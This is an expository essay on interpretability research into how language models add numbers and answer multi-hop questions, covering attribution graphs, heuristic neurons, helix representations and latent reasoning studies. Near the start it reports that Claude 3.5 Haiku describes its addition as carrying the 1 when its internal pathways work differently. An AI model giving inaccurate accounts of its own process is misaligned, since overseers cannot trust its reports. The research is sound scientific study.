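# Do heuristic mechanisms show that language models do not reason?

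## How researchers look inside a language model, and what the dispute is about

When asked for 36+59, the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the calculation inside the model and found several parallel pathways, some estimating the size of the sum and others computing its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

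Lindsey and his co-authors, who work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, call the pathways heuristics. A heuristic is a simple rule that uses part of the available information and doesn't guarantee the right answer on its own. "The sum is somewhere near 92" is an example, since it leaves the last digit open. Much of the case that language models reason rests on their right answers to sums and puzzles. If a handful of rough rules explains those answers, and the model's account of its own method is wrong, then perhaps the answers were never good evidence of reasoning. This is a debunking argument, which removes the support for a claim by giving another explanation of the evidence. Opponents reply that combining rough rules reliably into right answers may be a way of reasoning, and that people use such rules too. Both sides rely on experiments inside the model, so it matters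 what those experiments can establish.

### What happens when a model answers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a string of tokens, it computes which token is likely to come next. The computation passes through a stack of layers of two main kinds. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another's. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information within each position, using many simple units called neurons. Each layer reads from a shared channel called the residual stream and adds its result to it, so later layers can use what earlier layers wrote. One run through the whole stack is called a forward pass and produces one token. To write a sentence, the model repeatedly adds the new token to its input and runs again.

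A model can answer a question in two ways. It can answer at once, doing all the work within the forward pass that produces the answer, which Lindsey and colleagues describe as computing "in its head". Or it can first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and each step becomes input to every later pass. The model produced the 95 in a single pass. It wrote the sentence about carrying the 1 in later passes, so that sentence can't have contributed to the answer.

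### Four ways of looking inside

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies these computations. Much of its work involves looking for circuits. A circuit is the subset of a network's components, with their connections, that carries out a given task.

The bluntest method is ablation, which means switching off some components and seeing what the model can no longer do. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, set the activity of chosen components to zero and measured the loss of accuracy on six tasks. Removing almost any components does some damage, so they also removed a random set of the same size and mix of component types, and counted only the difference between the two losses. In one test, they switched off components that belonged to the circuit for addition but not to the circuit for a second task. The models lost 95% of their accuracy at addition and 25%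 at the other tasks. Because the experimenters changed the models directly, this is causal evidence that the models need those components to add, but it doesn't show what the components compute.

Activation patching is more delicate. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three forward passes. Take a prompt on which the model has to pick the right verb after "The key". The experimenter runs it once and records all the internal activity, then runs an altered prompt, "The keys". On the last run the model gets the original prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites the activity of one component with its activity from the altered prompt. If the model now leans towards "are", that component was carrying the information about number. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the importance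 of a component *e* as a difference between two runs:

S(e) = Y(x, M_e(x′)) − Y(x, M_e(x))

Here x is the original prompt, x′ the altered one, M_e the activity of the component on a given prompt, and Y some measure of the output, such as how much more likely the model is to produce "is" than "are". Patching also provides causal evidence, but it measures the component's effect relative to a particular x′, so changing x′ changes the test.

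Both methods involve switching off or overwriting parts of the model, and single neurons are often poor targets because one neuron typically responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to describe the model's activity in terms of features, which are patterns that often respond to something a person can name. Only a few features are active at any moment. (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that people use "feature" both for the pattern inside the model and for the property of the text that it responds to. Here it means the pattern.) One such network is a sparse autoencoder. Lindsey and colleagues used a related kind, a cross-layer transcoder, with 30 million features. They named features by reading passages on which each one was active, and they put one that responded to text on law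 and government in Texas into a group labelled "Texas". A label like that is based on correlation, so it doesn't establish whether the model uses the feature for anything.

Attribution graphs are meant to answer this question. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". They then replaced the model's MLP layers with the transcoder's features to get a more readable "replacement model", and computed how much each active feature contributed to each later one. The strength of an arrow in the graph is the earlier feature's activity multiplied by the weight of the connection. For the acronym, the graph had three main paths, one from each of the words Digital, Analytics and Group, through features for "say this letter in this position" to the output.

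The arrows in the graph describe causal effects in the replacement model, but they are only hypotheses about the original. Researchers test these hypotheses by intervening on the original model. On the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph ran from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features that they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered Sacramento. That result is hard to explain unless the model was using some internal representation of the state.

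### How much weight the evidence can bear

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, that the published cases are the successes, and that even these capture a small fraction of what goes on in the model. They offer the cases as existence proofs that a certain mechanism operates in a certain context. The replacement model also matches the original only loosely. In the companion work by Ameisen and colleagues, on a smaller model with 18 layers, the best replacement model picked the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. This figure somewhat understates the match because they had left out the easy prompts, where the original was more than 80% confident. For each prompt they add correction terms that make the outputs match, but nobody can interpret these terms. The original graphs also took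 the attention layers as given, so they showed what information moved between positions but not why. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added an account of attention a few months later in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

These gaps weaken one side of the dispute more than the other. The method is suited to showing that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses approximate pathways when it adds 36 and 59, but a graph that leaves out most of the computation can't show that the model uses nothing else. Any argument against reasoning that depends on this stronger claim is therefore weaker than the vivid example suggests.

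Researchers have replicated the attribution-graph technique to a degree. Neuronpedia, an open platform for interpretability research, has published replications and extensions by people from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode. Circuit findings in general have held up less well in tests. Méloux and colleagues resampled the example prompts a hundred times for each of three standard tasks in three small models, and reran an automated circuit search each time. They measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either, so identical circuits score 1. The average overlap was 0.56, below the 0.8 they tentatively propose as the minimum for stability. Rewording the prompts gave a higher overlap, 0.80. Changing the settings of the search could lower it much further, in one case to 0.09 with the typical circuit.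 *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes the same instability when researchers replace examples with others that mean the same thing.

Li and Subramani found that whether a circuit recurs across examples of a task, and whether it is specific to that task, depends on the size of its components. Circuits built from whole attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) and MLP blocks had mostly the same components from one example to the next. But switching off another task's circuit harmed performance about as much as switching off the task's own, with a difference of 0.7 percentage points under their main search method. Circuits built from single neurons were specific to their task, with a difference of 29.4 points, but few neurons recurred. In the median case, shared neurons made up 3.9% of an example's circuit. Their early results for circuits built from sparse features, in one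 small model, look similar to those for neurons, which suggests that an attribution graph of one prompt may not generalise to other prompts.

However, the extracted circuit can change while the computation stays the same. Makou and colleagues had five models from the Pythia family copy sequences of common or rare tokens, and extracted 75 circuits. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and looked different. Yet each kind worked on the other's inputs, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The instability may come largely from which of several redundant connections are included in the circuit. If so, a broad description such as "one path for the size, another for the last digit" should hold up better when the circuit is extracted again than a list of specific components. This is an inference from copying and grammar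 tasks in small models, and nobody in these studies reran the addition case in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The evidence that models do reason also has weaknesses. Several groups have reported "reasoning features", which they identified because the features are more active on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested such features in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from other text. They then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature, words like "Wait" or "Let", into text with no reasoning in it. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active. Counting only large effects, the range in their main results is 23% to 66%.

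For the features that survived, the researchers used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to guess what each feature detected and write counterexamples. Some were texts without reasoning that should activate the feature, such as a chatty complaint about a noisy coffee machine. Others were paraphrases of real reasoning that should not activate it. The researchers examined 248 features and judged that none was a genuine reasoning feature. Amplifying three of the top-ranked features in one model never improved its scores, and amplifying one of them cut accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%.

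The test is severe because an adversary gets up to ten rounds to find a failure, so a feature that tracked reasoning only roughly would not pass. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single features, and a model could spread whatever it uses for reasoning across many of them. Their result removes one reason for believing that models reason, but it gives no reason to think that they don't.

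### Three claims that people run together

"The model can add" may mean that it gets sums right, that it has a general ability to add that extends to sums it was not trained on, or that it adds by a certain procedure, such as working through the columns and carrying. "The model reasons" is ambiguous in the same way, and much of the dispute arises because people switch between these meanings.

Researchers can most easily establish that a model gives right answers, because they only have to test it and mark the results. It is harder to show that the model has a general ability. Psychologists call such an ability a construct, meaning something a test score is supposed to measure but may not, for instance if the model has memorised the test. Evidence for a general ability comes from the model's performance on new problems of varied kinds and from the pattern of its errors.

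The claim about procedure is a separate one. Williams and colleagues observe that many algorithms can solve the same task, so success doesn't reveal which one a system used. They add that behaviour is still useful evidence, because different algorithms tend to fail in different cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, similarly distinguish an explanation that yields the same outputs as the model from one that also follows the same intermediate steps. The explanation that the model gets 95 by carrying the 1 meets only the weaker standard.

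The experiment on 36+59 gives direct evidence about the model's procedure, but the model's answer is still correct. How the experiment affects the claim that the model has a general ability depends on whether that ability requires a particular procedure. Few people would say that addition does, since a pocket calculator works in binary and nobody denies that it adds. Reasoning is much less clear, because many people use the word for a way of reaching answers as well as for success in reaching them.

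## How language models add two numbers

Addition is convenient for studying how a model works internally because there are only 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, so a researcher can run them all through the model and record when each feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues plot each feature's activity on a square, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. A feature that responds to the size of one number appears as a band parallel to an axis, one that responds to the size of the total appears as a diagonal band, and one that responds to last digits appears as a regular grid. For two-digit sums, this plot describes the feature's behaviour completely, which is rare in interpretability work.

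### 36+59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The pictures for Claude 3.5 Haiku show three kinds of features. "Add" features detect one of the two numbers by its approximate value or its last digit. "Lookup table" features detect a combination, such as a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. "Sum" features detect a property of the total.

On the low-precision path for 36+59, a feature for "add something near 57" feeds a lookup feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", and this feeds a feature for totals near 92. On the units path, features for a number ending in 9 feed a lookup feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which feeds "the total ends in 5". Each feature raises the scores of the answers that fit it. Many numbers end in 5 and many are near 92, but 95 is the only one that gets a strong push from both paths. (The graph by Ameisen and colleagues also includes a path of middling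 precision.)

Neither path carries a 1. The school method needs a carry because it adds the tens separately from the ones. The low-precision path estimates the whole total, so its estimate already includes the extra ten from 6+9. But the estimate has to be within about 5 of the correct sum. If it were 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the model's answer would be ten too low.

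The lookup features look like a detour, but Ameisen and colleagues show that the model needs some intermediate step. A feature adds a contribution from the first number to a contribution from the second and becomes active if the result is above zero. Write f(x, y) for that result. Because f is a plain sum of two contributions,

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

Suppose a feature reads the two numbers directly, adding a separate contribution from each, and is active when the result is positive. If it is active for both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, because those two pairs use the same four contributions. It therefore can't be active only when the total is 5. A feature can respond to a single pair, however, and later features can collect the pairs that share a total. Lindsey and colleagues compare the units lookup to the table of one-digit sums that many people know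 by heart.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal activity. When they did this to the features for the final 6 of 36, the units path failed, the estimate near 92 stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. That answer has the correct tens digit, and 8 is the last digit of 9+9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 should then give 92, from 6+6, but the model answered 91, and the researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits. Suppressing the rough-size features damaged the estimate but not the units path. These results are causal evidence that the two paths operate separately, though nobody can yet predict exactly what the model will answer when one of them fails.

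Lindsey and colleagues then looked for the "6 plus 9" lookup feature in ordinary text and found it active in places with no plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements, an observation began at minute 6, earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model predicted an end at minute 45. The feature was also active in a financial table where a column of costs rose by a fixed amount from row to row. Another example was a list of references that cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict the year, the model combined the volume number with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. Volume 36 counted from 1959 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with a "9 plus 9" feature, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if the feature has the same function there as in a bare sum. This result is hard to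 reconcile with the idea that the model has only memorised strings like "36+59=95".

The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step without outputting it. Given the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", it correctly continues with 27. The features for 4+5 push towards the output "9", but when other features mark the expression as unfinished, the 4+5 features also feed the circuitry that multiplies by 3. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how the model recognises that a reference list or a table calls for addition.

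### A bag of heuristics

The word "heuristics" for these paths goes back to a study of neurons published a few months earlier, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024). It examined four openly available models with 6 to 70 billion parameters: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The prompts were bare arithmetic problems such as "226-68=", with numbers from 0 to 300 and all four basic operations. The researchers gave no worked examples and didn't train the models further, because they wanted to see what ordinary training had produced.

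They first looked for the circuit, patching in activity from a different sum such as 21+17. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP layers in the second half of the model compute the answer there. To check that they had found the right components, they fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activity and calculated the circuit's faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that the circuit keeps:

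F(c) = [NL(c) − NL(∅)] / [NL(M) − NL(∅)]

NL is the model's score for the right answer divided by its highest score for any answer. M is the whole model, c is the model with only the circuit working, and ∅ is the model with every component fixed at its average. A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. In Llama3-8B, the average over the four operations was 0.96, with multiplication lowest at 0.90.

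They then looked at single neurons. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the layer, were enough to get the arithmetic right. Many had recognisable activation patterns. One neuron is strongly active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226−68, it slightly raises the score of the right answer, 158, along with the scores of many wrong ones. Other neurons respond to results with a certain digit in a certain place, to numbers that leave a given remainder on division, or to two equal numbers. Each is weak evidence for 158, and the model reaches the right answer by adding up their effects.

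An automatic procedure sorted the neurons into types. For each candidate pattern, it listed the sums that fit the pattern and an equally long list of the sums on which the neuron contributed most. If the lists overlapped by at least 60%, the neuron counted as a match. The procedure sorted 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation into at least one type. That figure is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because the candidates included ranges of several widths with many starting points, remainders for eleven different divisors, and digit patterns. A neuron therefore had many chances to match something and could match several patterns at once. Nikankin and colleagues chose the 60% threshold by estimating the false matches by hand, and they acknowledge that the categories are human ones.

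Their two ablation experiments are stronger evidence. In one, they switched off all the neurons of a single type and tested the model on 100 sums that fit the type and 100 that didn't. Accuracy dropped from about 95% by an average of 29 points, generally more on the sums that fit. One would expect a partial loss if several types of neuron contribute to every answer, although some neurons also failed to respond to sums that fit their pattern. In the other experiment, the researchers took one sum at a time, used the numbers and the right answer to work out which patterns it fit, and switched off neurons of those types. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off equally many neurons of types that the sum didn't fit. The labels therefore predict which neurons matter for a particular sum, which arbitrary labels would not do.

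The researchers also checked whether the rules had replaced an earlier method, using public snapshots of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 of training, the earliest that was any good at arithmetic, to step 143,000. The final model's heuristic neurons had emerged gradually. On average across snapshots, those already present accounted for 79% of what the heuristic neurons contributed. Switching off 25 heuristic neurons per layer took accuracy almost to zero at every snapshot. The researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced a different method.

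To explain the errors, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong sums had more relevant neurons on average than the right ones, so the errors did not come from a lack of rules. But those neurons together contributed less to the correct answer. The difference is small and the sample is only 100 sums, so this explanation is tentative.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use many memorised rules that work only in combination, a method between a robust algorithm and memorised answers.

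### Waves, helices and clocks

Other researchers have found a more uniform mechanism in similar models. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that any pattern over a range of numbers can be written as a sum of waves. A wave with period 2 peaks at every even number (or every odd one), a wave with period 10 peaks at every number with a given last digit, and a wave with period 520 has a single broad hump across the numbers from 0 to 519.

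Researchers trained GPT-2-XL further on sums of numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% of new sums right. Between layers 20 and 30, the model's best guess was seldom exact but often within 10 of the right answer. For "Put together 15 and 93", some layers raised the scores of all numbers near 108, while others raised all even numbers or all numbers with the same last digit as 108. These patterns can be described as waves along the number line, with long waves locating the approximate answer and short waves picking the exact number within that range. The sum of the five strongest waves peaks at 108.

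Zhou and colleagues then filtered out long or short waves from the two kinds of layer:

| Waves removed | Attention layers only | MLP layers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (rough size) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short (last digit, odd or even) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without long waves in the MLP layers, the model was off by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the last digit right. Without short waves in the attention layers, it was off by less than 6. As in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model computes the approximate size of the sum and its last digit separately, and one can fail without the other.

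The short waves seem to come from training on ordinary text. When the researchers trained GPT-2-XL on addition alone, starting from random weights, it had no such waves. It reached only 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2-small reached 54% when trained the same way, but 100% when the researchers gave it the number embeddings (the vectors that first represent each number inside a model) from a model pre-trained on text.

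Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, turned this into a proposal for a complete procedure. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99, and found that the models' internal activity for a number *a* closely fits the formula

helix(a) = C · B(a)ᵀ

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

B(a) lists nine quantities, and the fitted matrix C places them in the residual stream. The first quantity grows steadily with *a*. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle, like a clock hand that goes round once every T numbers. The numbers 16 and 36 have the same position on the circle with T = 10, but they differ in the first quantity. A point that goes round a circle while moving along a line traces a helix, hence the name.

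To show that the models use this structure, the researchers ran a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the model's internal activity for that number with the fitted helix for the right one. In GPT-J this raised the score of the correct answer by up to 7.2. The increase was 8.3 when they used the real activity for the right number, and 6.1 when they used a standard statistical summary of that activity with the same number of dimensions as the helix. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

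On clocks, adding is turning. The hand for *a* + *b* is the hand for *a* turned further by the angle for *b*, and the trigonometry is a school identity:

cos(a+b) = cos(a)·cos(b) − sin(a)·sin(b)

For 36+59, the hand on the T = 10 clock starts at 6, moves forward nine places and stops at 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on one-layer networks that learn to add on a circle. They propose that in GPT-J a small set of attention heads copies the helices for *a* and *b* to the last position, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for *a* + *b*, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores for answers. The 1% of neurons with the largest effects were enough to complete 80% of the sums. Replacing the inputs of those neurons with fitted waves preserved about three quarters of the performance.

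Kantamneni and Tegmark show the helices for *a* and *b* going into the middle layers and the helix for *a* + *b* coming out, but they couldn't isolate the crucial step, the multiplications in between, and they offer the trigonometric identity as a hypothesis. This gap matters because some one-layer networks that add on a circle use a different procedure, called the Pizza algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark also suggest that Clock may be one of several methods in a model, partly because the helix for *a* + *b* had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

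### Where the accounts agree and conflict

Nikankin and colleagues find that language models add with a bag of rules, while Kantamneni and Tegmark find a trigonometric algorithm, though both studies include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Much of the conflict disappears at the level of single neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the input to a neuron as a sum of waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, and the neuron responds strongly only when this input is high enough. If the main wave has period 10 in the total, the neuron is active for totals with a certain last digit, and Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a digit pattern. If the main wave has period 100, the neuron is active for one range of totals in every hundred, so over a limited set of sums it looks like a rule for a range. Nikankin and colleagues classified neurons by when they are active, while Kantamneni and Tegmark used a formula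 for why they are active. A direct comparison of the two lists of neurons in GPT-J would show how far they overlap.

Ameisen and colleagues reached a similar reconciliation for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They describe the features they found both as heuristics in the sense of Nikankin and colleagues and as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the Clock method. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) goes further and treats the addition circuit in Llama-3.1-8B as a general and reliable algorithm, while noting that it consists of parallel computations that are each ambiguous alone. Whether such a mechanism counts as an algorithm depends partly on how the word is defined, which a later section discusses.

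The accounts also disagree about the models themselves, specifically about how ordered the computation is. Nikankin and colleagues describe an "unordered combination" of heuristics, whereas in the Clock account GPT-J first builds a representation of the total and then reads the answer from it. "Unordered" fits the last stage, where many small contributions add up, better than the earlier stages. Nikankin and colleagues themselves found that neurons that respond to one number often pass information to later layers, and each path in Claude 3.5 Haiku runs from add features through lookup features to sum features. But Ameisen and colleagues found that almost no feature in their models represented the full answer until the very last layers. This is more compatible with a helix whose separate circles each carry part of the answer than with a model that computes the total early and then looks it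 up.

The studies also differ on which layers do the arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues found that the attention layers of GPT-2-XL do most of the last-digit arithmetic. In the other two studies of open models, attention mainly moves the numbers to where the MLP layers can combine them. GPT-2-XL is an older model that Zhou and colleagues had trained specially on addition, and either fact could explain the difference. They found similar waves in GPT-J and Phi-2 without special training, but they ran the filtering experiment on GPT-2-XL.

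Waves also do not explain all of a model's arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku has important features for numbers that begin with 9 or with 95, which a short list of waves cannot describe. In GPT-J, the helix did worse than the statistical summary on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving a simple equation for x. Among the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found important for an operation, roughly 45% were specific to that operation. The evidence for one uniform procedure is therefore strongest for adding and subtracting small numbers, and weaker for arithmetic in general.

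The two groups may also have reached different conclusions because they tested GPT-J under different conditions. It got 80.5% of additions right with numbers up to 99 and some instructions in the prompt, but 23% with numbers up to 300 and a bare prompt. Both groups ran their patching experiments on sums that the model had answered correctly, but a mechanism that succeeds on about a quarter of the problems is likely to look more like a patchwork than one that succeeds on most of them. This can't be the whole explanation, because Nikankin and colleagues built their case mainly on Llama3-8B, which got 97% of additions right.

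### Longer numbers and larger models

In all the experiments on open models so far, the answer was a single token, so the model produced it in one forward pass. Longer numbers take several tokens, which makes carries difficult. Changing 478+521 to 478+522 changes every digit of the answer, from 999 to 1000, but a model that writes its answer from left to right has to choose the first digit before it has written the last. Nikankin and colleagues caution that their conclusions might not hold for models that split numbers into single digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark make the same point about Gemma-2-9B, which does split them and must need some additional procedure to put the digits together.

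Small transformers can learn to handle carries, which accurate long addition requires. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a model to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out the algorithms it had learned. They then copied its weights into a larger model and trained that on a mixture of 80% subtraction and 20% addition. The larger model was accurate and used the inserted circuits for both operations. This shows that a transformer can learn a reliable and reusable method for long addition, but not that a general language model does, because the small model was trained only on addition. Training material matters, since in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues a model trained only on addition never developed the waves that models trained on text have.

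Work from 2025 on general models suggests some digit-by-digit processing. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for separate digit positions in simple arithmetic, and its interventions confirm that these circuits cause the corresponding digits of the output. This is closer to adding in columns than the "near 92" path is, but the paper describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) tested Gemma-2 9B on "off-by-one addition", where every example in the prompt has an answer that is one too high, such as 3+4=8. Such text is probably rare in the training data. The model got 33% of new cases right with four examples and 86% with sixteen. The study traces a circuit that picks up the extra +1 from the examples and applies it. A model that had only stored the answers to sums would have no obvious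 way to do this, so the result supports the conclusion drawn from (4+5)*3 that models can use the result of an addition in a further step.

The evidence gets thinner as models get larger. Llama3-70B, the largest open model in these studies, gave Nikankin and colleagues results much like those for the smaller Llama3 model. Switching off the relevant neurons reduced its performance more than that of GPT-J or Pythia, and they suspect that larger models develop the bag of heuristics further. Zhou and colleagues could study only the errors of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, because these models are closed. All the wrong answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were off by a multiple of ten, as were 87% of those from PaLM-2. They take this as a sign of the same mechanism, since a bad estimate of size combined with a correct last digit produces such errors. But column addition with a forgotten carry also produces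 them, as when 36+59 becomes 85, so the errors don't show which method the models used.

Claude 3.5 Haiku is the only commercial model among these whose internal process for addition anyone has traced, and the detailed work covers sums of two-digit numbers. None of the studies described here examines the internals of a more recent frontier model or tests whether a frontier model adds long numbers in a single pass by the same two paths. There is reason to doubt that it could. An exact last digit and an estimate to within 5 are enough for 36+59, but for a total in the hundreds of thousands the estimate would still have to be within 5, which requires much greater relative precision. A model that gets such sums right without writing out steps must also have exact paths for the higher digits, work through the number in pieces, or have some way of carrying. An attribution graph for a sum like 478,221+521,779,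 where every column produces a carry, would help show which.

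## Multi-step questions answered without written steps

Researchers call questions that combine two facts multi-hop questions, with one hop for each fact. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model could first find the state, Texas, and then its capital, Austin. They call Texas, the item in the middle, the bridge entity. The model could also go straight from Dallas to Austin, because the two names often occur together in text. Either route gives the whole answer, whereas the two paths for 36+59 each supply only part of the sum, so you can't tell from a right answer which route the model took.

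### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group the researchers labelled "say a capital", which raises the scores of capital cities in general. The Texas and "say a capital" features push the output towards Austin, both directly and through a further group labelled "say Austin". The shortcut also appears in the graph, as direct positive connections from Dallas features to Austin features.

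The researchers then suppressed one group at a time in the original model, pushing its features below zero as in the addition experiments. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but left the Texas features active. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. So the model represents the state separately from the kind of answer wanted. The experiments don't show that the answer has to pass through Texas, because the route through Texas and the route that skips it both start from the Dallas features, and suppressing them disables both.

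Some of these effects are also less informative than they look. The method holds the layers before a chosen point at the altered values, so features in those layers must change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final answer.

The swap of Texas for California is more informative because the two routes then lead to different answers. The prompt still contains Dallas, so the shortcut favours Austin, but the model output Sacramento. A memorised sentence about Dallas could not produce that answer, so the later layers must be able to take a state from the earlier ones and find its capital. Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

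However, the swap doesn't measure how much the Texas route contributed to the original answer. The Texas features normally raise the score of Austin, so pushing them below zero can make them lower it. The researchers also chose how strongly to activate California. A route that overrides the shortcut under these conditions may or may not contribute most to the answer when the model runs without intervention.

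### Hidden steps across thousands of questions

The Dallas example is one prompt in one model. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how common such hidden steps are. They built 45,595 prompts of 52 types and ran them through LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. One prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

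The first-hop test replaced the song with another one, such as "Thriller", and converted the model's activity at the end of the description into scores for possible next tokens. It succeeded if the first token of "Stevie Wonder" scored higher with "Superstition" than with the other song. The second-hop test shifted the activity slightly in the direction that raises this score. It succeeded if the model's predictions then moved closer to its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

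Chance would give 50% on each test. In the layer with the clearest effect, the first hop succeeded on 71% of prompts in the smallest model and 78% in the largest. The second hop succeeded on 64% in the smallest and 61% in the largest, so it didn't improve with size. Both hops succeeded on 46% of prompts in the smallest model, against 25% by chance. But two unrelated tests with those separate success rates would both succeed on about 45% of prompts, so the joint figure adds little to the separate ones.

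Results varied widely around these averages, depending on the type of question. For the national anthem of a country identified by its president, both tests succeeded on 66% to 82% of prompts, depending on the model. In the largest model, 12 of the 52 types showed what Yang and colleagues call strong evidence of hidden two-step reasoning. They describe the route as operating in more than 80% of the prompts of these types, but the threshold they used for the count is 64%, the product of 80% for each hop. The tests also measure only the direction of a change, not its size. However, the researchers examined one layer at a time and may have missed other routes, so they suggest that their figures could be a lower bound.

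In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tried to remove queries that models could answer by shortcut before examining the models' internal computations. They started with 82,020 queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. If a model still answered Yoko Ono to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", they discarded the query for that model. This removed roughly 10% to 14% of the queries, depending on the model. The filter removes queries that a model can guess from half the question, but not those it answers by having memorised the whole combination.

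The researchers then studied six models from the LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Pythia families, with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they examined 172 to 656 queries that it answered correctly and 202 to 595 that it got wrong despite knowing both facts separately. They took the model's internal activity at the word "Imagine" and inserted it into another prompt that makes the model describe the entity represented there. On the correct queries, the description named the bridge entity in 46% to 75% of cases. In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 8.9 on average, and the final answer became readable at the last word of the prompt at layer 13.5. On the failed queries, both became readable later, at layers 11.9 and 17.2.

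This suggested that the model may fail because it identifies John Lennon too late, after the layers that store the fact about his wife have already run. To test this, Biran and colleagues copied activity from a later layer into an earlier one and continued the computation from there, so that the model could try the lookup again. This "back-patching" produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed queries. These figures are a best case, because a query counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has hundreds of pairs.

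The order of the hops is less clear than this account implies. At the last word, the answer was readable slightly earlier, on average, than the bridge entity in three of the six models. *Layer-Order Inversion* (January 2026) examines whether successive hops occupy successive layers and, if they don't, what else could explain the models' successes.

### Invented facts and newer models

Researchers can rule out memorised answers by inventing facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes experiments in which models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o received further training on invented facts and then had to combine two facts without writing out any steps. They failed when both facts were invented, but could succeed when one was a real fact they already knew. No text could have contained the combined answer, so the successes are strong evidence of a hidden step. The failures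 show that a model can know two facts without being able to combine them.

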